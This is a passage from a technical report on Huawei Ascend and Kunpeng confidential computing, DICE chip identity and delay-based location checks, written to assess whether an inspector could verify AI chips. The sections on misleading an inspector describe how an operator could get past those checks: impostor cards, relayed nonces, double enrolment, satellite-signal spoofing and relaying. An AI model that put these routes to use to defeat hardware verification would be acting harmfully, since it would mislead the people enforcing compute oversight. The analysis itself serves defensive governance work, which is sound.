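The same manual lists two Nvidia accelerators, the A100 and the L20, as compatible with cVMs. According to Huawei's *Feature Updates*, virtCCA 1.7.0 adds support for running a trained model on a single Ascend card from a container inside a cVM. That entry does not mention training or work spread over several cards. The devices listed for the CCA Kit are network cards, drives and hardware for Chinese encryption standards, and include no NPU or GPU.

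CoDA protects the path between the cVM and the card from software on the host, but gives less protection against someone who can open the server. Huawei says in the white paper that CoDA aims to "encrypt and isolate" the path, but also that the device need not support encryption or decryption. A card that cannot decrypt must receive unencrypted data, so an owner with suitable equipment could read or alter the signals between the processor and the card.

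The cVM also cannot verify what device is attached to it. Huawei states that virtCCA's passthrough "does not support device authentication". The cVM can list the attached device, but the name and model number come from the device itself. An owner could install a programmable card that gave an Ascend card's identifiers, and the cVM's report would look the same, because neither token describes the device.

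This would still improve on the serial-number readout from the data centre in Shenzhen. If the driver ran in a cVM with an approved measurement, the operator would need an impostor card, altered NPU firmware or equipment on the PCIe connection to falsify the readout. Each of these takes more skill than editing a text file, but a government or a large company could manage any of them.

TDISP, an industry standard for attaching devices to cVMs, requires the device to take part in the protection. Huawei chose not to wait for TDISP because it requires new chips and slow changes to the PCIe standard. Arm's token format doesn't cover devices yet either, as the draft by Frost and colleagues has only a note to add a token for them. Until Kunpeng servers can authenticate devices, a cVM could identify an Ascend card only if the card signed the cVM's nonce with its own key.

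## Confidential computing on the Ascend chip

An Ascend card could sign a verifier's nonce if the chip had its own trusted execution environment and kept a signing key there. Huawei has published two accounts of such an environment. Dhar and colleagues explain the design of their prototype, Ascend-CC, in detail, while Huawei's 2025 white paper describes a feature called the NPU TEE much more briefly. Both designs would protect a customer's model and data from the server that holds the card.

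### How the chip runs a model

A neural network runs as a long series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Each kind of operation has its own small program, called an operator. Before a run, the host copies the operators, the input and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) into the NPU's memory. It then sends the NPU a series of tasks, each specifying an operator and the memory it should use.

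On the chip, the task scheduler passes the tasks to the AI cores, which do the arithmetic. When the last task finishes, the host copies the result back.

The host can normally access the card's memory throughout this process, so an administrator could copy the weights, read a hospital's patient records, or replace an operator with one that does something else. Running the driver in a cVM prevents other host software from accessing the card, but this works only with certain Kunpeng processors, and the data still reaches the card unencrypted.

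### Removing the host's access

Dhar and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all the software on the host, including the operating system and the NPU's driver. Ascend-CC needs no TEE on the host processor, so it could also work in an Atlas server with Intel processors. The design also covers cases where the model's owner and the data's owner distrust each other. For example, a software company may want to hide its weights from a hospital, while the hospital wants to hide its patients' scans from the company.

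A run goes roughly as follows:

1. The owners of the model and the data agree on encryption keys with the NPU. The host passes on the messages but does not learn the keys.
2. The owners encrypt the weights, operators and input. The host copies the encrypted files into the NPU's memory.
3. The host delegates this memory to the NPU, which removes the host's access to it.
4. The NPU decrypts the files, checks the tasks and runs them.
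5. The NPU encrypts the result before the host can read that memory again.

The NPU has to remove the host's access before it decrypts anything. Otherwise, the host could copy the decrypted weights before losing access. Without access, the host also cannot replace an operator after the NPU has checked it and before the NPU runs it.

This design leaves most of the ordinary AI software unchanged, because the host still moves files and submits tasks. A tap on the PCIe connection would reveal only encrypted files. The host can still cut the power or prevent a job from starting, so the design protects the secrecy and correctness of a run but does not guarantee that it happens.

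### Checking each task

Even with encryption, the NPU could run the wrong model, because the host chooses the tasks and could submit genuine operators in the wrong order or leave some out. Suppose a bank's fraud model multiplies a payment record by its weights, adds a correction and compares the total with a threshold. A dishonest administrator could leave out the correction, and the model would approve payments it should block. The administrator could also make an operator write its output to memory the host can read.

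Dhar and colleagues address this with task attestation, in which the NPU checks each task and the program it calls before the AI cores run the task. The check needs a trustworthy description of the intended model, which must come from the model's owner and not from the host. In the bank's case, the NPU would reject the shortened series of tasks.

Task attestation protects a customer who already knows which model should run. An inspector usually wants to find out which model an owner has run, though the NPU would need to examine the same tasks for either purpose.

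### The test on an Ascend 910A

The researchers tested Ascend-CC on the 910A with language models that included Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3. The slowdown was 0.91 per cent for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028 per cent for one with 8 billion.

The relative overhead probably falls as models get larger because the NPU checks tasks, not individual calculations. The larger model has 64 times as many parameters but does not need 64 times as many tasks, since each task can multiply much larger matrices. If so, the relative overhead would be even lower for the largest current models. However, these two figures do not measure the overhead of training on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange data and would have to encrypt or otherwise protect it.

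The design still depends on a trustworthy NPU and does not cover side-channel attacks, so it is better suited to a customer than to an inspector who suspects the chip's owner.

### The NPU TEE

Huawei describes the NPU TEE as a "full-stack confidential computing system" whose trust boundary is the NPU. The host's operating system, drivers and AI software lie outside that boundary, as they do in Ascend-CC. A TEE extension component isolates the NPU's memory and connects the chip to a trusted bus.

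The isolated region, or private memory, holds everything a job uses, including the user's input, the model's parameters, intermediate results, the operators' working space and the KV cache. A language model stores its calculations on earlier parts of a conversation in the KV cache so that it does not have to repeat them. An administrator who could read this cache might be able to reconstruct what a user had typed. The component blocks the host from accessing any of this data.

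The NPU clears the memory after one user's job and before the next user's, which prevents one customer's data from reaching another. An inspector who examined the card after a training run would also find nothing of the model in the cleared memory, so the chip would have to record any evidence of the workload during the run.

The NPU TEE uses the chip's root of trust to measure the software on the NPU and produce a report containing "the NPU identity and security status". This is the closest the white paper comes to describing the report an inspector would want, but Huawei does not define "identity" or "security status". The identity could be a number unique to one chip or a certificate that many chips share, and the security status could be a full list of firmware hashes or a single value for "secure". Huawei also does not specify which key signs the report, who certifies that key, or whether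 the report includes a verifier's nonce.

Huawei also says that Ascend supports continuous measurement of key files, access-control policies and the NPU's running status. These measurements could reveal changes made after start-up, which a TPM's boot registers cannot do. Huawei says the purpose is to detect changes to important NPU software, and does not mention recording which models customers run.

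It is unclear how closely the NPU TEE follows the Ascend-CC prototype. In the white paper, Huawei does not cite the prototype or explain how the chip checks individual tasks. Huawei also does not make clear whether the TEE extension component is a circuit or software. If it is software, Huawei might be able to add it to older chips with a signed firmware update, which the prototype suggests is feasible. If it is a circuit, only chips made with it can have the NPU TEE.

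### Tying a model to one chip

Huawei's Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC) disguises a model's weights so that they work only on a particular NPU. It is meant for companies that sell their models to customers and worry that someone will copy the weights and run them elsewhere. It can also disguise users' inputs and the model's answers.

The chip must decrypt encrypted numbers before it can calculate with them, whereas obfuscation changes numbers in a way that still lets the chip calculate with them. Huawei does not give its formula, but a toy example shows how such a scheme can work.

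Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The input (1, 2) then gives (4, 6). The model's owner chooses two secret rules:

- For inputs, add the second number to the first, so that (1, 2) becomes (3, 2).
- For outputs, add twice the first number to the second, so that (4, 6) becomes (4, 14).

The owner builds both rules into a disguised matrix with rows (2, −1) and (4, 1). The chip multiplies the disguised input (3, 2) by this matrix and gets (4, 14). Anyone who knows the output rule can subtract twice 4 from 14 to recover the true answer, (4, 6). A thief who copied the disguised matrix and gave it the ordinary input (1, 2) would get the wrong answer, (0, 6).

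In general, if the matrix *P* represents the input rule and *Q* the output rule, the disguised matrix is *W*′ = *QWP*⁻¹ and the disguised input is *x*′ = *Px*. The chip calculates

*W*′*x*′ = *QWP*⁻¹*Px* = *QWx*,

which is the true output *Wx* in its disguised form.

The toy scheme is weak because an attacker who saw two suitable inputs and their disguised forms could solve for *P*. A real scheme must resist this and also handle the non-linear steps between a network's layers. Huawei claims that an attacker with high-level system permissions cannot restore the original data, but the white paper includes no proof or independent test.

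The NPU generates and stores PMCC's secret values, called obfuscation factors, in its secure area and ties them to that chip. Small additional operators in the secure area apply the factors during a run, so PMCC relies on the NPU's confidential computing environment. The data remains disguised in host and NPU memory and on the connections between cards. The factors can be replaced or revoked, and separate policies can be set for each task, session or customer.

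Customers can choose which machine disguises the text. In client mode, the user's device disguises each request and restores the answer, so the server never has the readable text. In server mode, the server does both, which requires fewer changes to the user's software but exposes the text on the server unless the host has its own protection. The weights stay disguised in both modes.

Huawei says the slowdown is less than 1 per cent when PMCC protects only the users' data, and around 5 per cent when it protects the weights, with or without the users' data. With a 5 per cent slowdown, a service that needed 100 cards would need about 105. Huawei does not name the models or cards behind these figures.

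An inspector could use PMCC for a limited identity test by supplying a small model tied to one NPU and sending it new inputs. Correct answers would suggest that this NPU had processed them. But the owner could forward the inputs to that chip at another location, and the test would fail if anyone else had a copy of the factors. A signed report would be simpler and would not depend on a secret formula.

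PMCC could also make it harder to inspect a workload. A program in iTrustee might search the host's memory for models being sent to the card, but it would find only disguised weights. To identify the model, an inspector would need the owner's cooperation or a report from inside the NPU.

### Combining Ascend and Kunpeng

Protecting the NPU alone does not protect users' prompts on the host, where ordinary software for running language models, such as vLLM, receives them and prepares them for the accelerator. If the host cannot be trusted, this preparation has to happen on the customer's own computer or in a protected part of the server.

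Huawei offers the second solution in its A+K (Ascend and Kunpeng) platform. The customer's software runs in a cVM on the Kunpeng processor, using virtCCA or CCA, and the model runs in the NPU TEE. A security protocol on the bus between the two chips prevents other software on the server from reading their data or exchanging data with them. A prompt could then travel from the user to the NPU and back without the administrator seeing it.

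A cVM that uses CoDA, Huawei's framework for attaching ordinary devices to cVMs, cannot verify that an Ascend card is genuine. In the combined platform, the Kunpeng processor and the Ascend NPU each have their own root of trust, and Huawei states that the software on both is measured and remotely attested. The Kunpeng processor could therefore authenticate the NPU before sending it any data.

Huawei does not explain in the white paper how the two reports fit together. If the Kunpeng and the Ascend sent separate signed reports, an owner could combine a report from a server in one building with a report from an NPU in another, and both signatures would be valid. To prevent this, one chip's report has to refer to the other's, much as virtCCA's platform token contains a hash of the key that signs the cVM token. For example, the Kunpeng could check over the bus that the attached card holds the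 NPU's private key, then include a hash of the matching public key in its report.

Huawei Cloud's planned xEnclave would come closer to this. Before an NPU's TEE could join a job, it would have to authenticate itself to a set of roots of trust spread across several devices. Those roots would check the NPU's hardware identity and measurements and add the results to the xEnclave's registers, so a customer could verify the processor and all the accelerators with one request.

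### Clusters and UnifiedBus

Training a large model requires many NPUs, which exchange data far too quickly for ordinary encryption software. Huawei proposes a system called Unisec, which would encrypt this traffic in hardware at up to terabits per second. Unisec would form a trusted group for each job and admit only servers and chips that had passed measurement. Members would share a master key and derive separate keys from it for each session.

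A list of the members of such a group would show an inspector how many genuine chips worked on the same job. Huawei does not mention keeping such a list. It also does not state whether the admission check would distinguish individual chips or only confirm that each one ran approved software.

UnifiedBus, Huawei's interconnect for large clusters, lets processors and NPUs in different servers share memory, which makes a cluster behave more like one computer. This sharing also increases the damage a hostile device could do, since a card that joined the bus under a false identity might read memory across the cluster.

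In the white paper's closing chapter, Huawei says it plans to build link encryption, per-port access control, and device identity authentication into UnifiedBus and the devices that use it. Confidential computing would then extend from single servers to whole clusters, with hardware-based remote attestation.

The white paper is not enough to establish what UnifiedBus already requires of a device. An inspector would need to check the bus's technical specification for whether authentication is mandatory, whose certificates a device accepts, and whether the identity belongs to one chip or a whole product line. They would also need to know which of these functions a given Atlas cluster implements and has turned on.

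### What products contain in 2026

Huawei does not say which Ascend generations support the NPU TEE, PMCC or the combined platform, but it does assign its access controls for managing clusters to the "next-generation" platform. This contrast suggests that Huawei considered the NPU TEE available by September 2025.

The *Ascend Product Overview* does not specify which products support the NPU TEE. It divides Huawei's data-centre products into the Atlas A3 series, the Atlas A2 series and an older series that includes the Atlas 800 models 9000 and 9010. It refers readers to each software component's own list of supported products for compatibility. A buyer who wanted the NPU TEE would therefore need such a list for Huawei's confidential computing software, or a written answer from Huawei about a specific model.

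The clearest claim of actual use concerns Celia, the assistant on Huawei's phones. When a phone cannot handle a request itself, it sends encrypted data to a cloud server. According to Huawei, the model there runs in "the Ascend NPU confidential computing domain", where administrators cannot reach the weights or intermediate results. If this is accurate, Huawei has used some form of the NPU TEE in a consumer service. Huawei does not say which Ascend chips the service uses.

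In Huawei's Celia example, the cloud server must pass a TPM-based remote attestation before it can receive a user's data. A TPM normally reports on the host's software, and Huawei does not say that the phone also checks a report signed by the NPU. The phone could therefore confirm that the server was approved without receiving direct proof of which accelerator it contained.

In Huawei's example for companies that want to protect a model throughout its life, the model loads into a confidential environment "such as Kunpeng virtCCA/CCA", and Huawei does not mention the NPU TEE. virtCCA supports running a model on a single Ascend card, but this is only weak evidence that customers can buy the NPU TEE, because a cVM can use a card through CoDA even if the card has no TEE.

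### The Ascend plug-in in Global Trust Authority

openEuler's Global Trust Authority accepts evidence from Ascend NPUs, so some form of software for checking Ascend reports exists. This is an advance on the Kunpeng Security Libraries. According to the Trusted Computing Group, in the early design for those libraries, the service would attest the server and return the status of a PCIe device inside it, so the administrator would have received the device's status through the host.

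As with other hardware, support for Ascend consists of two libraries, an attester on the server and a verifier on the attestation service. A configuration file at each end determines which libraries load at start-up, so an operator has to turn on Ascend support at both ends. A service with only the TPM plug-in would not check the NPU.

openEuler's guide for developers does not give the contents of the Ascend evidence. The guide lists the software needed to build the whole service, which includes development kits for TPMs, virtCCA and iTrustee but none for Ascend. The attester may therefore obtain its evidence at run time from software already on the server, such as the NPU's driver. That would be safe if the NPU signed the evidence before handing it over. If the driver assembled the evidence itself, the server's owner could falsify it.

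The guide also treats Ascend and DICE as separate sources, which leaves open whether Ascend evidence uses a DICE key, although Huawei says that the chip supports DICE. The source code of the two Ascend libraries should answer these questions. An inspector would look in the attester for the call that obtains the report, and in the verifier for the following checks:

- whether the verifier compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent
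- which root certificate it accepts, and whether that certificate leads to a key unique to one chip
- which firmware measurements it compares with reference values, and where those values come from
- whether it rejects a chip in a debugging mode

The Ascend verifier can probably use the service's shared modules for nonces and certificates, but their existence is no proof that it does.

### Comparison with Nvidia

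Cloud customers can find more specific documentation for Nvidia's accelerators. In February 2026, the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud published instructions for gn8v-tee, a rentable server type that combines an Nvidia GPU with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The GPU starts in a confidential mode. A filter on the PCIe connection stops the host from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory, and a similar filter blocks other GPUs.

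The driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU using SPDM, an industry standard for communication between a processor and its devices. A program in the virtual machine can then request a report from the GPU. The report contains signed information about the hardware, as well as measurements of the GPU's state and VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The customer compares these measurements with reference values from the manufacturer.

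Intel's documentation says customers can use its attestation service, Trust Authority, to check such reports for the GPU alone or together with the virtual machine that uses it. Intel recommends the combined check, because a genuine GPU does not protect data that the host has already exposed. One request can cover up to eight Nvidia GPUs, which could be a whole machine, since many AI servers have eight accelerators. The result contains an overall verdict and separate details for each device.

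The table sets this beside Huawei's white paper.

| | Nvidia GPU | Ascend NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Product named | Yes, a rentable server type | No chip or server named |
| Protected connection to the host | Encrypted channel set up with SPDM | An unnamed "extended security protocol" |
| Contents of the report | Signed hardware information, firmware and state measurements | "NPU identity and security status" |
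| Source of reference values | The GPU's manufacturer | Not stated |
| Several chips in one check | Up to eight, with details for each | Planned for xEnclave |

Nvidia's system also has limits for an inspector. It serves customers who want to protect their data, and the reference values come from Nvidia itself. But a foreign inspector can learn from public pages what the report contains and which service checks it. Huawei would need to publish the report format, the root certificate, the reference values and a list of supported chips before anyone outside the company could write an independent verifier for Ascend and know which cards it should work on.

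## Could the hardware report which chip it is?

An Ascend chip could probably prove which chip it is. Huawei says its NPUs support DICE, a standard way to give each chip its own signing keys, and the management software for a recent Ascend card has functions that return attestation evidence and a certificate. It is less clear who issues the certificate, whether it belongs to one chip or to a whole product line, and whether older cards have anything similar.

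A label is a number that software reads from a chip, such as a serial number, and anyone who has seen it can repeat it. A chip with a cryptographic identity holds a private key that no other chip has, and it proves this by signing a new nonce. Someone who has collected its earlier signatures still cannot produce the next one.

### Labels on Ascend and Kunpeng chips

Administrators can read an Ascend card's labels with npu-smi, a command-line tool, or with programs that call the DaVinci Card Management Interface (DCMI), Huawei's library of management functions. Another tool, Ascend-DMI, displays the card's serial number and each chip's die ID, according to Huawei's *Real-Time Device Status*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and its ID stays the same if a technician moves the card.

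| Label | What it distinguishes | Where software can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Card serial number | One card | npu-smi, Ascend-DMI |
| Electronic label | One card, through its manufacturing data | DCMI |
| Die ID | One piece of silicon | Ascend-DMI, DCMI, the NPU driver |
| UUID | One chip | The NPU driver |
| Board ID | Probably a board design | DCMI, the NPU driver |
| Device ID, slot number | A position in the server | Ascend-DMI, DCMI |

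The device ID is a logical number that the software uses to refer to a chip. It does not identify the physical chip, because a replacement could get the same number.

Huawei (2025) defines the die ID in the driver's source code as five 32-bit numbers. That is enough to give every chip a different value, but the definition has no field for a signature or a nonce. Nothing in these interfaces suggests that the other labels are signed either.

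Huawei supports Ascend-DMI on physical machines, in containers and in virtual machines for the Atlas 800 training server (model 9000), so a tenant may see the same labels as the owner. The tools do not always return every label. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Inference Card User Guide (Model 3010)* says that npu-smi sometimes cannot query the serial number.

The management controller can read a chip's ID without going through the host's operating system. *Get Chip DIEID Info* (2025), from the open-source management-controller project openUBMC, describes a command that reads the die ID of a chip from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company. A modified NPU driver could not falsify this reading, but the owner also controls the management controller. The request also has no room for a nonce, since it contains only a command code, an offset and a length.

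Kunpeng hosts are better able to report their identity, because iTrustee's identity key and the instance ID in virtCCA's platform token can each tie a signed report to one server, though neither identifies the Ascend cards inside it.

### How DICE gives a chip its own key

DICE starts from a random secret *U* in the chip, which differs from one chip to the next. When the power comes on, fixed code hashes the first piece of updatable firmware, *F*₀, and combines the hash with the secret:

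*D*₀ = HMAC(*U*, Hash(*F*₀)).

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody can calculate the result without the key. The hardware then blocks access to *U* until the next restart and passes *D*₀ to the firmware.

The firmware uses *D*₀ as the starting value for generating a private and a public key, called the device key here. The chip does not have to store the private key, because it generates the same one at every start. Before starting the next piece of firmware, *F*₁, it repeats the process:

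*D*₁ = HMAC(*D*₀, Hash(*F*₁)).

The chip signs its reports with a second key pair, generated from *D*₁. It uses the device key to sign a certificate for this reporting key, and the certificate includes the hash of *F*₁. The manufacturer has already certified the device key, so a verifier can follow the chain from the report to the manufacturer's root. The certificates therefore show which chip signed the report and which firmware it had started. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* places firmware evidence such as this hash in extensions to X.509 certificates, the type that websites use.

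The toy rule from measured boot illustrates the first step. It multiplies the chip's secret by 31, adds the firmware's hash, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. In this example, chip A's secret is 200 and chip B's is 641.

| | Old *F*₀ (hash 412) | New *F*₀ (hash 530) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 630 | 748 |
| Chip B | 343 | 461 |

The two chips get different values from the same firmware, and each chip's value changes with the firmware. An owner who got a modified *F*₀ to run on chip A would therefore get a key the manufacturer had never certified. The toy rule is insecure because anyone who learned the value 630 could add 118 to find 748, the kind of shortcut that HMAC prevents.

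### What changes after a firmware update

If an update replaces only *F*₁, the device key stays the same, but the chip generates a new reporting key and certificate. The verifier can then confirm that the same chip is running new firmware. This also limits the damage from a flaw in *F*₁. An attacker who steals *D*₁ can sign false reports for the old version, but not for the fixed version, which has a different key.

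If an update replaces *F*₀, the device key changes too. The manufacturer's certificate then no longer matches the key, and the chip looks like an unknown one to an outsider. A manufacturer can avoid this by never changing *F*₀, or by giving the chip a permanent key that does not depend on firmware and using it to sign a certificate for each new device key.

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates, some permanent and some temporary, in the ConnectX-8 network adapter. The first three come with the device's software image, and the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. The adapter generates the last two each time it starts and signs its measurements with the key for the sixth. A verifier could use the fourth certificate to recognise the adapter after an update.

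An inspector would need to know which certificate identifies an Ascend chip. On Kunpeng, the first updatable firmware is BaseBIOS. If Huawei uses the BaseBIOS hash as the first DICE input, with no permanent key above it, every BaseBIOS update would give the processor a new identity.

### Certificates and enrolment

Huawei documents DICE for all three kinds of chip in an Atlas server. The white paper covers Ascend NPUs and BMC chips, and the Kunpeng page about the hardware root of trust adds Kunpeng processors. On that page, Huawei says that the eFuses hold a "root key" as well as the root public key. The root key could be the secret *U*, but Huawei does not state that the key differs from chip to chip.

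The fullest account of Huawei's use of DICE covers the QingTian controller in its cloud servers. Huawei says the controller authenticates the host using the chip's embedded key, firmware measurements and a key derivation algorithm, which are the elements of the formula for *D*₀. The cloud's control system also recognises each QingTian card by its hardware identity, even if someone has stolen a software password. Huawei therefore has practical experience with hardware identities, although here it is checking its own machines.

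An outsider can learn little from a DICE key until the manufacturer enrols it by recording the chip's public key and issuing a certificate for it. Enrolment is safest in the factory, where staff can see which chip produced the key. The published evaluation of Huawei's HSM firmware did not cover this step.

Enrolment can also happen later. For example, the central service of the Kunpeng Security Libraries certifies a server's TPM key. Such a service first needs proof that the key is in a genuine chip. TPM makers usually supply that proof as a certificate installed at the factory, and an NPU would need an equivalent.

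The best evidence that an Ascend product has such a certificate is *Interface List*, a reference to the DCMI functions for Huawei's Atlas 350 card. It lists "dcmiv2_get_attest_evidence" and "dcmiv2_get_attest_cert" alongside functions that read the die ID and electronic label. The card uses the Ascend 950PR chip, and Huawei announced it in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026).

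The function names do not show whether the evidence includes a verifier's nonce, who issues the certificate, or whether each chip has its own certificate. Someone with two cards could find out whether their certificates differ by calling the certificate function on both and comparing the public keys. Chips older than the Ascend 950 use a separate set of functions, so the list does not show that they can do the same.

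A verifier for the NPU would also need the exact layout of the signed document, the signature algorithm and the order of the certificates from the root down. Huawei Cloud publishes these details for its cloud enclaves. The verifier would also need to know which version of the DICE specification the chip follows, if Huawei follows the specification closely at all. In July, the Trusted Computing Group released *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft of version 1.3, for public comment with a warning not to design products from it.

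The driver's source code contains commands for revoking keys and loading certificate revocation lists. Huawei groups the list-loading commands with the firmware-upgrade functions, so the lists probably cover the keys that sign firmware, not the identities of individual chips. If so, a verifier would need another way to learn that a chip's identity key had leaked.

### Five premises

The case for a trustworthy identity report rests on five premises, and Huawei's documents support some of them much better than others.

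| Premise | Kunpeng processor | Ascend NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip has a unique secret | Implied | Implied |
| Nobody can copy the secret | Documented, as Huawei's claim | Documented, as Huawei's claim |
| Huawei certifies the chip's public key | Documented for virtCCA | Implied for the Atlas 350, unknown for older cards |
| The verifier has a list of the chips made | Unknown | Unknown |
| The chip answers a new request | Documented for virtCCA | Implied |

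The first premise follows from Huawei's use of DICE, which can distinguish chips only if each has a unique secret. If all Ascend chips of one model had the same root key, those running the same firmware would generate the same keys, and a signature would prove only that it came from some chip of that model.

An inspector would be worse off if the chip's owner extracted the secret *U* than if they stole a reporting key. With *U*, the owner could calculate the chip's keys for any firmware version whose hash they knew, so no update could repair the damage. They could do this on an ordinary computer and, after selling the chip, answer the inspector as if they still had it. Huawei says that its hardware prevents such extraction, but the published firmware evaluations did not test this claim.

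The Atlas 350 differs from earlier cards on the third premise. Its certificate function would have little purpose if the chip had no certified key. But the certificate could come from Huawei's factory or from a customer's own service, and an outsider would trust the two very differently.

The premise about a list depends on records as well as cryptography. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says that checks on a device's vendor, serial number and software suit cloud operators because these operators control their supply chains. A cloud company knows which cards it bought, but an inspector would have to get the equivalent information from Huawei's production records, and those records would have to connect each public key to a serial number or die ID. Otherwise, the inspector could confirm that a chip was genuine but could not match it with a sale. The simplest solution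 would be to include the die ID, which is currently unsigned, in the signed certificate.

The NPU's measurement report and openEuler's support for attestation evidence from Ascend chips both suggest that the chip can respond to a request, but neither suggests that its response includes the verifier's nonce.

If all five premises held, a valid report would prove that a particular chip had power and could receive messages when it signed the report. It would not show which server the chip was in.

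### Tying an NPU to its host

Reports from a Kunpeng host and an NPU have to refer to each other to show that the two chips belong together. Let *H* and *N* be the public keys of the host and the NPU, *h* and *a* the matching private keys, and *n* the verifier's nonce. The two chips could sign

*s*₁ = Sign(*h*, *n* ‖ Hash(*N*)) and *s*₂ = Sign(*a*, *n* ‖ Hash(*H*)).

The verifier would accept the pair only if each signature contained the hash of the other chip's key.

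The signatures are not enough if Linux specifies which key each chip names, because the owner could specify the key of an NPU in another building. A program in the host's protected environment would have to challenge the card directly, over a connection that Linux could not redirect. CoDA provides such a connection but does not authenticate the device, which could be done by having the card sign a nonce. An owner might still install equipment on the PCIe link to forward the challenge to a card elsewhere.

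Standards for a combined report are still in development. An IETF draft defines a Device Assignment Token, which holds a nonce and a set of claims about each attached device. The token can be included in the platform's attestation token, so one signature covers the host and its devices. The draft defines claims for devices that use SPDM, as Nvidia's GPUs do. An Ascend card would need to support SPDM or have its own set of claims.

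Atlas servers with Intel hosts pose another difficulty because the host and the NPUs come from different companies. IETF's *RATS Many-Verifiers* (2026) describes this situation, where assessing a machine requires trust in the processor and every accelerator. An inspector might have to send the host's evidence to a verifier with Intel's reference values and the NPUs' evidence to one with Huawei's, then confirm that both results refer to the same machine.

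### Four attempts to mislead an inspector

An inspector visits eight Ascend chips in Shenzhen and records each chip's public key. If each chip has its own certified key and its reports include nonces, the inspector can check the chips later by asking for signatures instead of a list of serial numbers.

If an operator moves an NPU to another server, the chip keeps its permanent key, so the inspector can still recognise it. The reporting key may change if the new server installs different firmware. An inspector who checked only the Kunpeng processor's identity would miss the move, because that processor could stay in Shenzhen after the operator had removed all the NPU cards from its server. The NPU's signature alone would not reveal the move either. The inspector would need a report that ties the NPU to its current host and a record of its previous host.

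**A host could answer for an absent NPU.** If chips are identified by labels, the host can print the missing chip's number. A signature requires the chip's private key, so the host cannot answer a new nonce if the chip is broken or switched off. But if the operator has moved the chip to Beijing and connected it to a network, a host in Shenzhen can forward the nonce there and return a genuine signature. The report would identify the chip correctly, but the inspector would be wrong to conclude that the chip was in Shenzhen. A check by protected software on the host would block forwarding through Linux, so the operator would have to tamper with the hardware connection instead.

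An operator who declares eight chips but has only seven could send two requests to the same chip. Both reports would lead to the same public key, so the inspector could find the duplicate by comparing keys. This comparison fails if several chips share a key or if the reports are anonymous, as in iTrustee's group setting.

Careless enrolment could also let one chip pass for two. This could happen if a chip's device key changes with *F*₀ and an online service certifies each new device key without linking it to a permanent one. The operator could enrol the chip with the old firmware, update it and enrol it again. If the chip allowed switching between the two versions, the operator could then answer under either identity, though not both at once. An inspector could require simultaneous answers, or accept only certificates linked to a permanent key.

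The inspector could not rely on counting devices in software, because Huawei's driver can divide one NPU into as many as 16 virtual devices. The inspector would also have to know whether a certificate identifies a die, a chip package or a card. The Ascend 910 has two different die IDs, so a count of distinct IDs could exceed the number of chips.

Identity reports can establish that a chip exists, but not that there are no others. If a locked room holds eight declared chips and an undeclared ninth, the ninth receives no nonce and signs nothing, so the other eight can pass every check while it runs.

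A full production list would help an inspector identify missing chips. If Huawei had enrolled 1,000 chips and their owners had accounted for 970, the inspector would know that 30 were missing and which keys to look for. The list would have to include every chip, because one that left the factory without an entry would never appear as missing. The list also would not show whether the 30 chips were in a scrapyard, in a warehouse or in use in another data centre.

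## Could the hardware report where the chip is?

Neither Huawei's white paper nor its Ascend and Kunpeng manuals describe a signed report of a chip's geographic location. An outside party might still be able to estimate the location by sending the chip a nonce to sign and timing the reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The server would need no location sensor, but the chip would have to sign quickly and in a predictable amount of time.

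Two passages in Huawei's documents could be mistaken for descriptions of location reporting, but neither describes it. The white paper mentions establishing where the communicating parties are, but the checks concern their software, not their geographic location. The foreword says attestation is meant to ensure the authenticity of "platform identities and running environments". A running environment is a set of software, so it can be identical in Shenzhen and Singapore.

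The other passage describes the signed identity document that Huawei Cloud gives each rented virtual machine. A customer can add a nonce to the request. The document lists the machine's specifications, instance ID, image ID, account ID, private IP address and creation time. None of these is a measurement of location. A private IP address has meaning only inside the customer's network, and machines in two countries can have the same one. Even if Huawei Cloud added a region name, its control system would copy it from its own records, so the signature would prove only what the operator had entered.

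### Satellite positioning

The standard attestation token has a field for a GPS location, but a server needs a satellite receiver to fill it in, and Huawei does not describe one on the Ascend chip. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites.

Adding a satellite receiver would not solve the problem. Satellite signals are too weak to reach a steel rack inside a data centre, so the server would need a cable to an antenna on the roof. The owner controls that cable and could attach a simulator that generates the signals for any chosen place. Some satellite systems now sign their messages, which makes a simulator harder to build, but the owner could instead leave an antenna at the declared site and forward its genuine signals to a chip in another city. The receiver would calculate the antenna's position and treat the forwarding delay as an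 error in its own clock.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several methods and finds those based on delay the most promising.

### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. If *T* is the total time, *p* the shortest time in which the chip can sign, and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

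*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*) / 2.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes 8 ms and the inspector assumes nothing about the signing time, the chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 km away. If the inspector knows that signing takes at least 5 ms, at most 3 ms remain for travel and the limit falls to 300 km.

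| Round trip | Minimum signing time | Limit in fibre | Limit by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | Not assumed | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 8 ms | 5 ms | 300 km | 450 km |
| 0.79 ms | Not assumed | 79 km | 118 km |

The last column gives the limit for radio signals, which travel through air at almost the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use the fibre speed and call it conservative. That is reasonable for ordinary internet traffic, which also takes indirect routes and waits in queues. But an owner who built a microwave link could send signals faster, so an inspector who suspected a government should use the radio limit.

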